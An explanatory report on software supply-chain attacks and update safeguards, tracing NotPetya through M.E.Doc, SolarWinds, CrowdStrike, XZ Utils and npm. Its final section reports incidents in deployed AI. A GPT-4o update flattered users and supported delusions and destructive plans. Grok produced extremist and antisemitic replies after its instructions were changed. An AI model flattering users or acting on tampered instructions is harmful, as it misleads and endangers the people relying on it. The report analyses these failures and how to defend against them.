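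The judges declined to say which other cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. The insurers got permission to appeal to the Supreme Court of New Jersey, but the parties settled just before the hearing, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The court dismissed the appeals at the parties' request on 23 January 2024. The 2023 ruling therefore stands, though it concerns only one clause under New Jersey law.

Mondelez's policy expressly covered damage from the malicious introduction of computer code. The company said NotPetya had ruined 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, and it claimed $100 million. According to court papers described by The Irish Times, its insurer, Zurich, at first handled the claim normally and promised an interim payment of $10 million. Zurich then refused to pay, citing the policy's war exclusion.

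Mondelez sued Zurich in Illinois on 10 October 2018, according to *Zurich Invokes War Exclusion in Battle Over Coverage for NotPetya Attack* (Levine and Ellis, 2019). The war exclusion in Mondelez's policy used the same phrase as Merck's but applied even to losses that hostile action had caused only indirectly, as quoted in slides published by the European Law Institute (2022). A jury might therefore have reached a different result from the New Jersey judges. *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reports that the companies announced a settlement on the day their two-week trial was due to close.

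### What the victims recovered

Neither settlement's terms are public, so nobody outside the companies knows how much the insurers paid. When the appeals court ruled in Merck's case, insurers were still disputing $699,475,000, just under 40 percent of Merck's cover. Commercial Risk's *Cyber war debate rumbles on as Merck settles with insurers* reports that more than 30 insurers had initially refused to pay and most had since resolved their claims. Merck probably recovered a large sum, but the last part came more than six years after the attack.

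Merck could stay in business and pay its lawyers while it sued dozens of insurers, but a small company in Kyiv that had lost its accounting records probably could not. No public record shows how many Ukrainian victims had insurance or received compensation. There is also no record of the attackers paying for the damage, so insurers and victims bore the cost.

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. The exclusion must apply to attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Each policy must also state whether it covers computers outside the affected state, and how the insurer and customer will establish who was behind an attack.

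Under these rules, an insurer could argue that NotPetya had impaired Ukraine's ability to function, because it disabled banks, ministries and the postal service. A bank in Kyiv might then get nothing, while Merck's computers in New Jersey might still be covered, depending on the policy. If the policy relied on a US government statement to identify the attacker, Merck would have had to wait 233 days for one.

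The 2022 rules would not have applied to the property policies that Merck and Mondelez held. Lloyd's had started requiring property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses in 2020. Companies now have a better idea of what their policies cover, but some victims of another attack like NotPetya would be less likely than Merck to be paid.

### What happened to M.E.Doc's maker

The day before the raid, the cyber police chief, Serhiy Demydiuk, said Intellect Service had ignored security warnings. "For this neglect, the people in this case will face criminal responsibility," he said, according to SC Magazine. The Ukrainian law firm Juscutum began looking for victims to join a lawsuit against the company, UNIAN reported. No conviction or award of damages has become public.

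Customers bringing such a lawsuit could have pointed to the outdated software on Intellect Service's server, but they could not have shown that the attackers got in through it. The company could have argued that newer software would not have kept out Russian military intelligence.

The family business now operates as Linkos Group and still sells the program as Medoc. Its managing partner, Olesya Linnyk, said in dev.ua's *One signature instead of a ton of papers* that more than a million people use the group's products every day. The group's commercial director cited hundreds of thousands of client companies in Komersant Ukrainian's *We have grown into an ecosystem of products* (2025). These are the company's own figures and include its other programs, but Medoc has clearly kept a large share of the market.

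Ukraine's tax rules help explain why. Large taxpayers already have to provide electronic audit files on request, and smaller businesses registered for value-added tax will have to do so from 2027. Linkos sells software that produces these files. A customer who distrusted M.E.Doc in 2017 still had to file a tax return, and changing accounting programs takes work.

In summer 2026 Linkos introduced a version of Medoc for managing documents in a web browser. dev.ua's *Ukrainian developer Medoc introduced a new web service for electronic document management* presents it as a convenience that customers don't have to install anything or wait for updates. Customers also have no update to examine or postpone, because Linkos makes the changes on its own servers.

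Linnyk says that attackers struck the company again on the evening of 23 February 2022, hours before Russia's full-scale invasion, and that it repelled them thanks to what it had learned from the 2017 attack. No published investigation confirms this. She also drew the lesson that "there is no system that cannot be hacked".

### New European rules for suppliers

The EU has since passed two laws that address gaps in the response to NotPetya. The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of a severe incident affecting a product's security, or of a flaw that attackers are exploiting, must send an early warning to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected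 users. It must then send a final report within a month of the notification for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw.

The Act's preamble gives an example of a severe incident in which an attacker puts malicious code into the channel that delivers a manufacturer's security updates. This is very close to what happened at M.E.Doc. But the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident. If Intellect Service had first become aware of it on 27 June, it could have met the deadline and still sent its warning long after the infection window of just over three hours had closed.

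A report in May, after the XData infections, would have been far more useful. If a similar law had applied in Ukraine, Intellect Service might have taken ESET's public warning more seriously and alerted the authorities, or it might still have maintained, as it did at the time, that the connection with M.E.Doc was a coincidence.

Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to distribute updates securely and, where technically feasible, provide security fixes separately from new functions. Customers can then install an urgent security fix at once and take more time over other updates. M.E.Doc's customers would have benefited less from this separation, because new tax forms can be urgent too. Breaches of the Act's main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

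Under the other law, the new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must compensate people harmed by defective products, and victims don't have to prove negligence. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or the supplier's. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

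Under the directive, a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to provide a necessary security update. Courts must also consider how an AI system's continued learning affects its safety. If a hacker exploits a defect, the hacker's part in the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

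It is less certain whether this would cover an update that attackers had secretly altered. The directive defines a manufacturer's control to include changes the manufacturer makes or authorises, and Intellect Service did not authorise the backdoor. But the definition also includes the ability to supply updates, which Intellect Service had. Courts will have to decide which part matters more in such a case.

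This would have made no difference to most of NotPetya's victims, because only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Neither Merck and Maersk nor a small company in Kyiv could have used it to recover lost business. A patient might have had a claim if the attack had led to an injury. According to the American indictment, Heritage Valley, a health network with two hospitals in Pennsylvania, went about a week without systems used in surgery, cardiology and radiology. But the New Jersey court found no evidence that NotPetya had injured or killed anyone.

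The two laws also treat software that customers use over the internet differently. The Cyber Resilience Act covers a remote service if an installed product, such as a phone app, needs it to work. It generally leaves out a service that people reach only through a browser, though other EU security rules apply to many cloud providers. An AI model that runs on its supplier's computers could therefore fall under the directive's liability rules but outside the Act's duty to report a hijacked update. Neither law governs sales of M.E.Doc in Ukraine, and Linnyk says the company will not expand abroad until after the war.

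### How well the measures worked

The police raid is the best evidence that action after the attack helped, because it cut the attackers off from the computers that still had the backdoor. Police said they acted because of "new activity" at M.E.Doc. According to the Associated Press' *Ukrainian police seize software company's servers*, a spokeswoman suggested the company had sent or was about to send another update. If that update was malicious, the raid prevented a second attack, but the police did not publish the update.

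Russia has not repeated NotPetya on the same scale. It used several wipers against Ukraine in 2022, but none did comparable damage around the world. The GRU may have taken the American objection to reckless malware seriously, as a defender of the later measures could argue, or it may simply have disliked seeing Rosneft and Evraz among the victims, or had no update channel as useful as M.E.Doc's.

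The same unit allegedly continued its attacks after Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, which suggests that blame and sanctions did not deter it. In April 2018, within weeks of the American sanctions, it targeted investigators of the Novichok poisoning, according to prosecutors, who also accuse it of attacking Georgia's parliament and defacing Georgian websites in 2019. Its alleged attack on the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics is not evidence against deterrence, because it came on 9 February 2018, six days before the two governments blamed Russia. EuRepoC (2023), a European research group that catalogues cyberattacks, calls NotPetya the first in a series of disruptive operations against Ukraine by the unit that seriously affected third parties.

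The 2020 charges did not end Russian attacks either. On the day of the 2022 invasion, an attack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and several other European countries. The EU, Britain and the United States later attributed it to Russia. The measures may still have made Russia more careful about how far its malware spread.

The police raid did the most to protect M.E.Doc's own customers from a repeat, and no later hijacking of the program's updates has become public. It worked because the servers that controlled the backdoor were in Ukraine, where the police could reach them. If the attackers could also have controlled the backdoor from servers abroad, it would have kept working after the raid. Even so, the police arrived seven days after the attack, which had spread through Merck's network within minutes.

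## Safeguards compared across other update failures

Police can seize a server only after something has gone wrong, but suppliers and customers can try to stop a bad update earlier. A supplier can sign its updates, send them to a few customers first and withdraw those that fail. Customers can wait before installing them. Since NotPetya, several attacks and one costly mistake at other suppliers have tested these safeguards.

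### Signed but altered updates

To sign an update, the supplier's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The customer's computer calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature with a public key it already has. An intruder who controls only the download server can swap the file but can't sign the new one.

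In 2020, attackers got an altered program past this check at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors large organisations' networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool they planted where SolarWinds compiled Orion's source code into a finished program. When compiling began, the tool replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual, and CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* confirms that the altered file's signature was legitimate. CISA attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, whereas the American indictment blames the GRU for NotPetya.

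According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders never changed the company's stored source code, so programmers who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. The intruders had been in SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before they tested whether they could insert code into Orion in October 2019. SolarWinds released the versions with the backdoor between March and June 2020. According to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the alarm came only after the security company FireEye detected intruders in its own systems that November.

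The usual figure of 18,000 SolarWinds victims counts possible installations, and far fewer customers may have been hacked. SolarWinds said in its first report to the US stock-market regulator that it had contacted about 33,000 customers and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version (quoted in Paganini, 2020, *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*). It later said the number came from download records. Some of those customers never installed the file, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't reach the attackers. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of internet address lookups that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers. The company had an interest in a low number, but said that US government estimates were consistent with its own.

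A signature check might have protected M.E.Doc's customers, depending on when the attackers swapped the module, which nobody has established. If they swapped it on the update server after Intellect Service had signed the release, customers' computers would have rejected the update. If they swapped it earlier, Intellect Service would have signed the backdoor itself, as SolarWinds did. The check had to work when the altered updates arrived in April, May and June, because by 27 June, the day of the NotPetya attack, the backdoor was already on customers' computers.

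### Several keys instead of one

In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) found that the update systems they examined relied on a single key to sign each file. They describe a 2008 intrusion at Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system. The intruder got malicious versions of the remote-login program OpenSSH signed with Red Hat's key. Red Hat believed that the key had never left its special hardware, but this didn't help customers, because the signatures were valid and there was no secure way to tell customers' computers to stop trusting those signatures.

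Samuel and colleagues responded with The Update Framework (TUF), a free design for update systems that divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys to trust for the other roles | Offline |
| Targets | The list of genuine update files, with their sizes and hashes | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists | Offline or on a server |
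| Timestamp | A dated statement of which snapshot is the latest | On a server, which signs automatically |

A customer's computer checks these files in order. The timestamp identifies the latest snapshot, the snapshot identifies the current targets list, and the list identifies the update. The program receives the update only if every check succeeds. The supplier can also require several keys for one role, so that a thief with one key can't sign anything customers would accept.

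Suppose Intellect Service had used this design, keeping three targets keys on separate, disconnected devices, requiring signatures from two of them, and storing the snapshot and timestamp keys on the update server. An intruder who gained full control of the server would have obtained only the server's keys. He couldn't have added an altered module to the targets list, so customers' computers would have rejected it. He also couldn't have made them return to an older, flawed release, because each computer records the version numbers it has seen. He could have held back new updates by signing the old snapshot as if it were current, but only until the signed lists expired. M.E.Doc's customers might have missed some new tax forms, but they would not have received a backdoor from that server.

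The benefit of several keys depends on keeping them apart. If each of the three keys has a 10 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 2.8 percent. If all three are in the same drawer, a thief can take them all in one burglary. Using several keys also takes time, and Intellect Service would have needed two people to fetch theirs about every five days. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* explains that root keys can be deliberately inconvenient for both the supplier and attackers, because the supplier seldom needs them.

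TUF also lets a supplier limit what each key can sign. Intellect Service could have let its tax specialists sign new forms with one key while requiring two other keys for any change to the program. An intruder who stole the tax specialists' key could then have sent customers a false form, but could not have replaced the module in which the attackers hid their backdoor.

TUF would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. Samuel and colleagues assume that the supplier's internal processes are secure. At SolarWinds, two or even five honest employees could have signed the altered version of Orion without knowing anything was wrong.

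### Checking how the program was made

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code and instructions can produce exactly the same finished file. If independent machines compile the program and one result differs, someone may have tampered with one of the machines. Okafor, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe such comparisons as a defence against changes that neither the programmers nor the users can see.

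SolarWinds adopted a form of this defence after the 2020 attack. It now compiles its software in three environments with separate logins and compares the results. Intruders would have to make the same change in all three to repeat the attack. This works only if the environments differ. Maersk's 150 domain controllers did not protect it from NotPetya because one stolen login could give access to all of them.

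The attackers probably left Intellect Service's source code alone, so comparing a copy freshly compiled from it with what customers received would probably have exposed the altered M.E.Doc module. Outsiders couldn't have done this because the source code wasn't public, so Intellect Service would have had to make the comparison itself or give the code to an auditor. It would also have had to check the files on the update server, since comparing copies inside the company would miss a swap made later.

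Some suppliers also record each signed release in a public log that anyone can read and nobody can secretly change. Okafor and colleagues cite Sigstore, a free service for signing software, as an example. Suppliers can search the log for signatures they didn't make, and customers can check that they received the same update as everyone else, which helps against attackers who send a special version to a chosen victim.

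SolarWinds would have entered the altered Orion in such a log as an ordinary release. At M.E.Doc, a log could have exposed a file swapped on the server after the company recorded the genuine one. It would also have given investigators a reliable list of what Intellect Service meant to release. But no one would have noticed a backdoor in the logged file itself until someone examined the file. Okafor and colleagues conclude that suppliers should combine several defences, because each has gaps in practice.

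### A small first group

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software, Falcon. No attacker was involved. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services, including airlines and hospitals.

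CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. Falcon reads rule files that describe suspicious behaviour. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that supplied the data filled in only 20. For more than four months this did no harm, because every rule of this type accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never checked it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a twenty-first item, went past the end of its list and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, Windows crashed too.

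CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule, and its automatic checker approved the July file. But the test rules accepted anything in the last field, and the checker was built on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 items, so neither check caught the fault. Running the new rule on any ordinary computer would have revealed it almost at once.

Staged release means sending an update to a small share of users first and widening it only if no fault appears. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of Falcon's main program were already released this way, first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. However, rule files went out to everyone at once so that Falcon could recognise new attacks quickly. A customer that had chosen an older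 version of the program could still receive the faulty file.

Consider a program with one million installations. The supplier sends each update to 1 percent of them and waits 24 hours before releasing it to the rest. If an update crashes computers within two hours, it affects about 10,000 machines, and the supplier can withhold it from the other 990,000. Now suppose the update contains a backdoor that does nothing noticeable for five days, like the one in the M.E.Doc update of 22 June. The first 10,000 computers work normally, so the supplier releases the update to everyone on the second day, and by the fifth day the attackers can reach all one million.

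By the same arithmetic, staging could have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file. The file was available for 78 minutes and reached an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. If the company had first sent it to 1 percent of the machines it eventually disabled, about 85,000 would have crashed. To limit the damage as much without staging, the company would have had to notice the crashes and withdraw the file in about 47 seconds.

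Limiting M.E.Doc's June update to 1 percent of customers for more than five days would have kept the June backdoor off most customers' computers on 27 June. But the attackers chose that date, and if they had known about the limit, they could have waited a little longer. The backdoor in Orion did wait, staying inactive for up to two weeks after installation, according to an analysis published by Google Cloud.

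A longer hold doesn't help much if the attackers choose their victims. Suppose SolarWinds had first sent the altered Orion to a random 1 percent of the 18,000 customers who downloaded it, and the attackers had planned to hack 100 of them. The chance that the first 180 customers included at least one target would have been about 63 percent. Even then, that customer would have had to discover a well-hidden intruder, and the attackers could have left the first group alone.

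If the update server alone decides who gets which version in a staged rollout, an intruder with full control of it can send his version to everyone. For staging to have protected M.E.Doc's customers, their own computers would have had to check the stages, for example against signed lists of permitted versions.

### Why withdrawing an update may not undo it

CrowdStrike released the faulty rule file at 04:09 UTC and restored the previous, working version at 05:27. Computers that first connected after 05:27 were safe, according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. The rollback protected machines that had not yet received the faulty file but could not repair many that had.

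Falcon starts early when a computer boots so that it can catch malware that also starts early. A computer with the faulty file could therefore crash before it had time to download the replacement already available on CrowdStrike's servers. It would then restart and crash again.

GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the fix, which was to start the computer in safe mode, where most extra software doesn't load, and delete the faulty file. If each repair takes a technician ten minutes, 8.5 million computers need about 1.4 million hours. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published repair scripts. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, which it had withdrawn after 78 minutes. The percentage is relative to the number online the week before the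 update, which usually varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

A supplier could design its program to recover by itself. For instance, if the computer crashes twice just after an update, the program could load the last version that worked instead of the new one. The old version would have to be on the customer's disk already, since the computer might not be able to download it. This would help after a mistake like CrowdStrike's, but not after NotPetya, which attacked the disk itself.

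Rollback is also less useful once attackers have had time to steal something. On 15 December 2020, several companies cut the SolarWinds attackers off from the internet address that their backdoor first contacted, much as police had cut off the M.E.Doc attackers by seizing the servers. CISA warned that this would not remove intruders who had already switched to other connections. Those intruders could also create login tokens that a victim's other systems would accept as genuine. A victim with such intruders might have to rebuild its whole network, even after replacing Orion.

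The clean M.E.Doc release of 17 May was possibly an accidental rollback that limited XData. After 27 June, a clean release could still remove the backdoor, but it could not restore a disk or take back the e-mail passwords that the June version had sent to the attackers.

TUF's protection against old versions makes it slightly harder to roll back a bad update. The protection is meant to stop attackers from getting customers to reinstall an old release with a known hole, but it also means that a supplier withdrawing a bad update has to sign a new list that points to the older file. If the signing keys are in a safe and two people have to fetch them, the repair may start later than it would have with a single key on the server.

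### Letting others install first

Customers can delay updates themselves and hope that someone else finds any fault first. This worked in 2024 with XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust and the right to publish releases. He put a backdoor into the 24 February release, which could have let him run commands on many servers through OpenSSH.

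Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer, published his discovery of the backdoor on 29 March. He had noticed that logins on his computer took about half a second longer than they should. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux. The stable versions that most organisations use add new software only after longer testing, so most servers were never exposed.

The backdoored release had been out for 34 days, so waiting a week or two would not have been enough. The delay also worked only because Freund was using a test version and investigated something most people would have ignored. Checking signatures would not have stopped the backdoor, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. Comparing the released package with the public source code would have helped more, because the package contained a script, needed to activate the backdoor, that was missing from the source.

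A shorter wait can protect users of npm, a public library of ready-made components, called packages, for JavaScript programs. A single package can end up in thousands of programs. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker took over a package called event-stream just by asking its developer to hand it over. At the time, 1,600 other packages used it and people downloaded it about 1.5 million times a week. Many packages run a script when they are installed, so malicious code in a package can run before the programmer uses it.

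In September 2025, a program called Shai-Hulud used such scripts to spread by itself. It searched a programmer's computer for credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages the programmer maintained. It infected more than 500 packages, and a second version infected several hundred more in November. Further self-spreading attacks followed in 2026. NotPetya had used administrators' credentials to move between computers in the same company, whereas Shai-Hulud used programmers' credentials to move from one supplier to another.

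Security companies watch npm closely and found many of the infected versions within hours or days. A programmer whose tools refused any version less than a week old would have avoided most of them. The download tool pnpm added a setting for this in September 2025. But malicious versions aren't always found quickly. Ohm and colleagues note that in 2017, a malicious version of CCleaner, a maintenance program for Windows, went undetected on its maker's official website for more than a month, and people downloaded it about 2.3 million times.

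Waiting a week to install each update would have protected M.E.Doc's customers from NotPetya, at least on the dates the attackers chose. A customer who did so would have been running a clean release when the attack came on 27 June, and would not have installed the June backdoor until 29 June. The same customer would have escaped XData on 18 May, because they would not have installed the altered update of 15 May until 22 May.

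This protection would have depended largely on luck. Nobody publicly identified the backdoor during the week after any of the three altered updates, so waiting would not have given customers a reason to reject them. A customer who waited a week would still have installed the April backdoor on 21 April and kept it until about 1 May. The attackers could also have postponed NotPetya by a few days if many customers had been waiting. Some customers couldn't wait because they needed a new tax form before a deadline.

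If everyone waits a week to install an update, ordinary users can't warn each other about it during that week. Waiting then protects people only if specialists examine the update in the meantime. Many security companies monitor npm, whose packages anyone can download and read. M.E.Doc received much less attention before NotPetya, and ESET's specialists found its backdoor only after they had reason to look.

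### The cost of delay

Delaying updates also delays security fixes. NotPetya spread partly through security holes that Microsoft had patched in March. Tom's Hardware's *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction* warned that more attacks through updates could lead people to switch off automatic updating, leaving them less secure. An accountant who switched it off after NotPetya would have been safer from another altered M.E.Doc update but more exposed to the next attack on Windows.

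Flawed software can remain in use for years even when a fix is free. A flaw in Log4j, a component found in a great many programs, became public in 2021. Grgic, Maksimovic and Laskov (2026), in *Propagation Model for SSC attacks*, report nearly 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025. About 13 percent of these, or 39 million, were of versions that still had a flaw. Ohm and colleagues cite research on npm that found inherited flaws in nearly half of the packages, mainly because developers had locked their programs to an old version of a component.

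Automatic updating also helps people who would otherwise never install a fix. A small company may have nobody who can judge whether an update is safe, and if its staff must approve each one, they may put it off for months. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the security hole an update closes, so customers who wait are easier to attack after its release.

How long to wait before installing an update depends on how quickly attackers exploit the vulnerability it fixes. Suppose again that a program has one million installations, and that attackers break into 100 unpatched machines a day. They would break into about 700 machines during a one-week wait, while a bad update that struck every installation would harm one million. The wait is therefore worthwhile if more than about one update in 1,400 is bad and someone discovers the fault during that week. If attackers break into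 50,000 machines a day, they would reach 350,000 in a week, and more than one update in three would have to be bad to justify waiting.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats a wiped disk and a brief crash as equally harmful. But it shows why one rule won't suit every update. Microsoft released its fix 105 days before NotPetya, so a company that waited a week to install it would still have had the fix in place 98 days before the attack. When attackers are already using a security hole before the fix appears, waiting even one day can lead to serious harm.

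Suppliers can send out urgent fixes quickly and ordinary changes more slowly, which will be easier once the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires them to separate the two. A new button or report can wait two weeks, while a fix for a flaw that attackers are exploiting goes out the same day. This answers much of the argument for fast updating, because customers could get urgent repairs quickly without having to accept every new feature just as fast.

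But the fast route needs safeguards too. CrowdStrike already had a slower and a faster route for updates, and the faulty file went out by the faster one. The company emphasised that the file contained settings, not program code, but Falcon crashed when it read them. Sending the file to a small group of customers an hour before everyone else would have exposed the fault, and the delay would have done little harm except to customers under attack in that hour. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

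An attacker who controls the update channel would label his update urgent to send it by the fast route. Limited keys can reduce this risk by letting the fast route change only a few parts of the program. Intellect Service could have reserved the fast route for tax forms, but a flaw in the way M.E.Doc read the forms could still have let an intruder in.

After the SolarWinds attack, CISA advised organisations that restored Orion to install all future updates within 48 hours. The attack had come through an update, but waiting somewhat longer would not have exposed the backdoor, which went undiscovered for months. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* gave similar advice after NotPetya, recommending that companies promptly patch systems running software like M.E.Doc and put them on separate networks with only the access they need. A company that follows this advice may still receive a bad update,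 but it tries to limit what the update can reach.

### The safeguards side by side

The table shows whether each safeguard would probably have prevented most of the harm in each case. The npm entries refer to the self-spreading attacks.

| Safeguard | M.E.Doc | SolarWinds | CrowdStrike | XZ Utils | npm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signing key | Only if the swap came after signing | No | No | No | No |
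| Several offline keys | Only if the swap came after signing | No | No | Only if a second signer had found the backdoor | Probably |
| Comparison with the source code | Probably | Yes, using separate build machines | No | Probably | Probably, if done before installation |
| 1 percent first, for 24 hours | No | No | Yes | No | In some cases |
| Rollback | Before 27 June only | No, if intruders had moved on | Only for machines not yet reached | Yes, for most users | Doesn't recover stolen credentials |
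| One-week wait | Yes, on the dates chosen | No | Yes, if customers had had the option | No | In most cases |

Most of these answers come from reasoning about how the safeguards work, because nobody has run the same attack with and without them. The M.E.Doc column is especially uncertain because it depends on where the attackers swapped the module. All the answers assume that the attackers would have acted the same way with the safeguards in place, but a competent attacker who faced a one-week delay would plan for it.

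The cases are also a poor sample, because the incidents at M.E.Doc, SolarWinds and CrowdStrike became famous when existing safeguards failed, and XZ Utils when an engineer noticed a slow login. Outsiders rarely hear about a computer that rejects an unsigned file or a supplier that withdraws an update after its first 100 users complain, just as they rarely hear about companies that contained NotPetya. So we can't tell from five well-known failures how often signing or staged release works, or which of them prevents more harm for its cost. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many updates suppliers send out each year and how many they stop at each check, but few suppliers publish those numbers.

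## Incidents in deployed AI systems

M.E.Doc's customers had the program on their own computers, so an expert could later compare one version with the next. ChatGPT users can't make this comparison because the model runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI can change it overnight without changing the name users see in the menu.

### How a deployed AI system changes

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier can change it for all users by replacing the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI trains an existing model on examples of good answers, then has the model write new answers and scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Further training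 makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to its GPT-4o model in about a year.

A supplier can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This takes minutes and needs no training.

Other changes happen on the customer's side. Programmers add extensions to their editors and build software from ready-made packages, many of which now connect that software to AI models. Agents, AI systems that use tools as well as produce text, often reach those tools through small programs called MCP servers. More than 10,000 public MCP servers were active by the end of 2025, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*. People can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and can't recall the copies.

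| Change | Who can see it | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for a hosted model | The supplier, and others only if it announces the change | Developers whose supplier offers dated versions, until it retires them |
| New standing instructions | The supplier, and others only if it publishes them | Usually nobody outside the supplier |
| New version of an extension or package | Anyone who reads the files | The customer, by staying on one version |
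| Change to an MCP server run by someone else | Its operator | The customer, by disconnecting it |
| New version of a downloaded model | Anyone can see that the file differs, but not what the new weights will do | The customer, by keeping the old copy |

People who use a hosted model through an ordinary chat window usually have the least choice over updates. Like customers of the new browser version of M.E.Doc, they can't inspect or postpone a change. Customers who install packages have more choice in principle, but many let their tools fetch the newest version automatically.

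### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new version over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised almost any idea a user proposed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports of answers that supported delusions and destructive plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

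No attacker was involved. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the test results and the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

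OpenAI had in effect used a staged release, a method that would probably have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024. Crashes would have counted against that update, but users may well press thumbs-up when a model flatters them. Suppose that users approve of 60 percent of the old model's answers and 65 percent of the new model's, and that flattery accounts for the whole difference. Testing ten times as many people would measure the difference more precisely without showing that flattery caused it.

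OpenAI watched early usage and users' comments for two days. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the full one about five days after. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

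The rollback was simpler than CrowdStrike's because the model was never on users' computers, so they had nothing to repair. But restoring the old version could not undo what people had done on the new version's advice. OpenAI has published no estimate of the harm from those actions. To make one, it would need to know what users did after they closed the chat.

OpenAI said it would test future updates for flattery, allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the measurements look good, and announce small changes too.

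### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. California time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its instructions on X without authorisation, according to an xAI statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Grok then began writing about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog.

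A *New York Times* reporter documented the behaviour the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI had restored the earlier instructions by 16 May but did not say exactly when. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

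Publishing the prompt reveals only one of the ways to change a chatbot. The Decoder points to tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The site suspected the company also used other controls, such as further training. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these controls.

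The next failure came less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July, when xAI updated the code that supplies Grok's instructions on X and accidentally restored outdated ones. These led Grok to imitate the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, and it published antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

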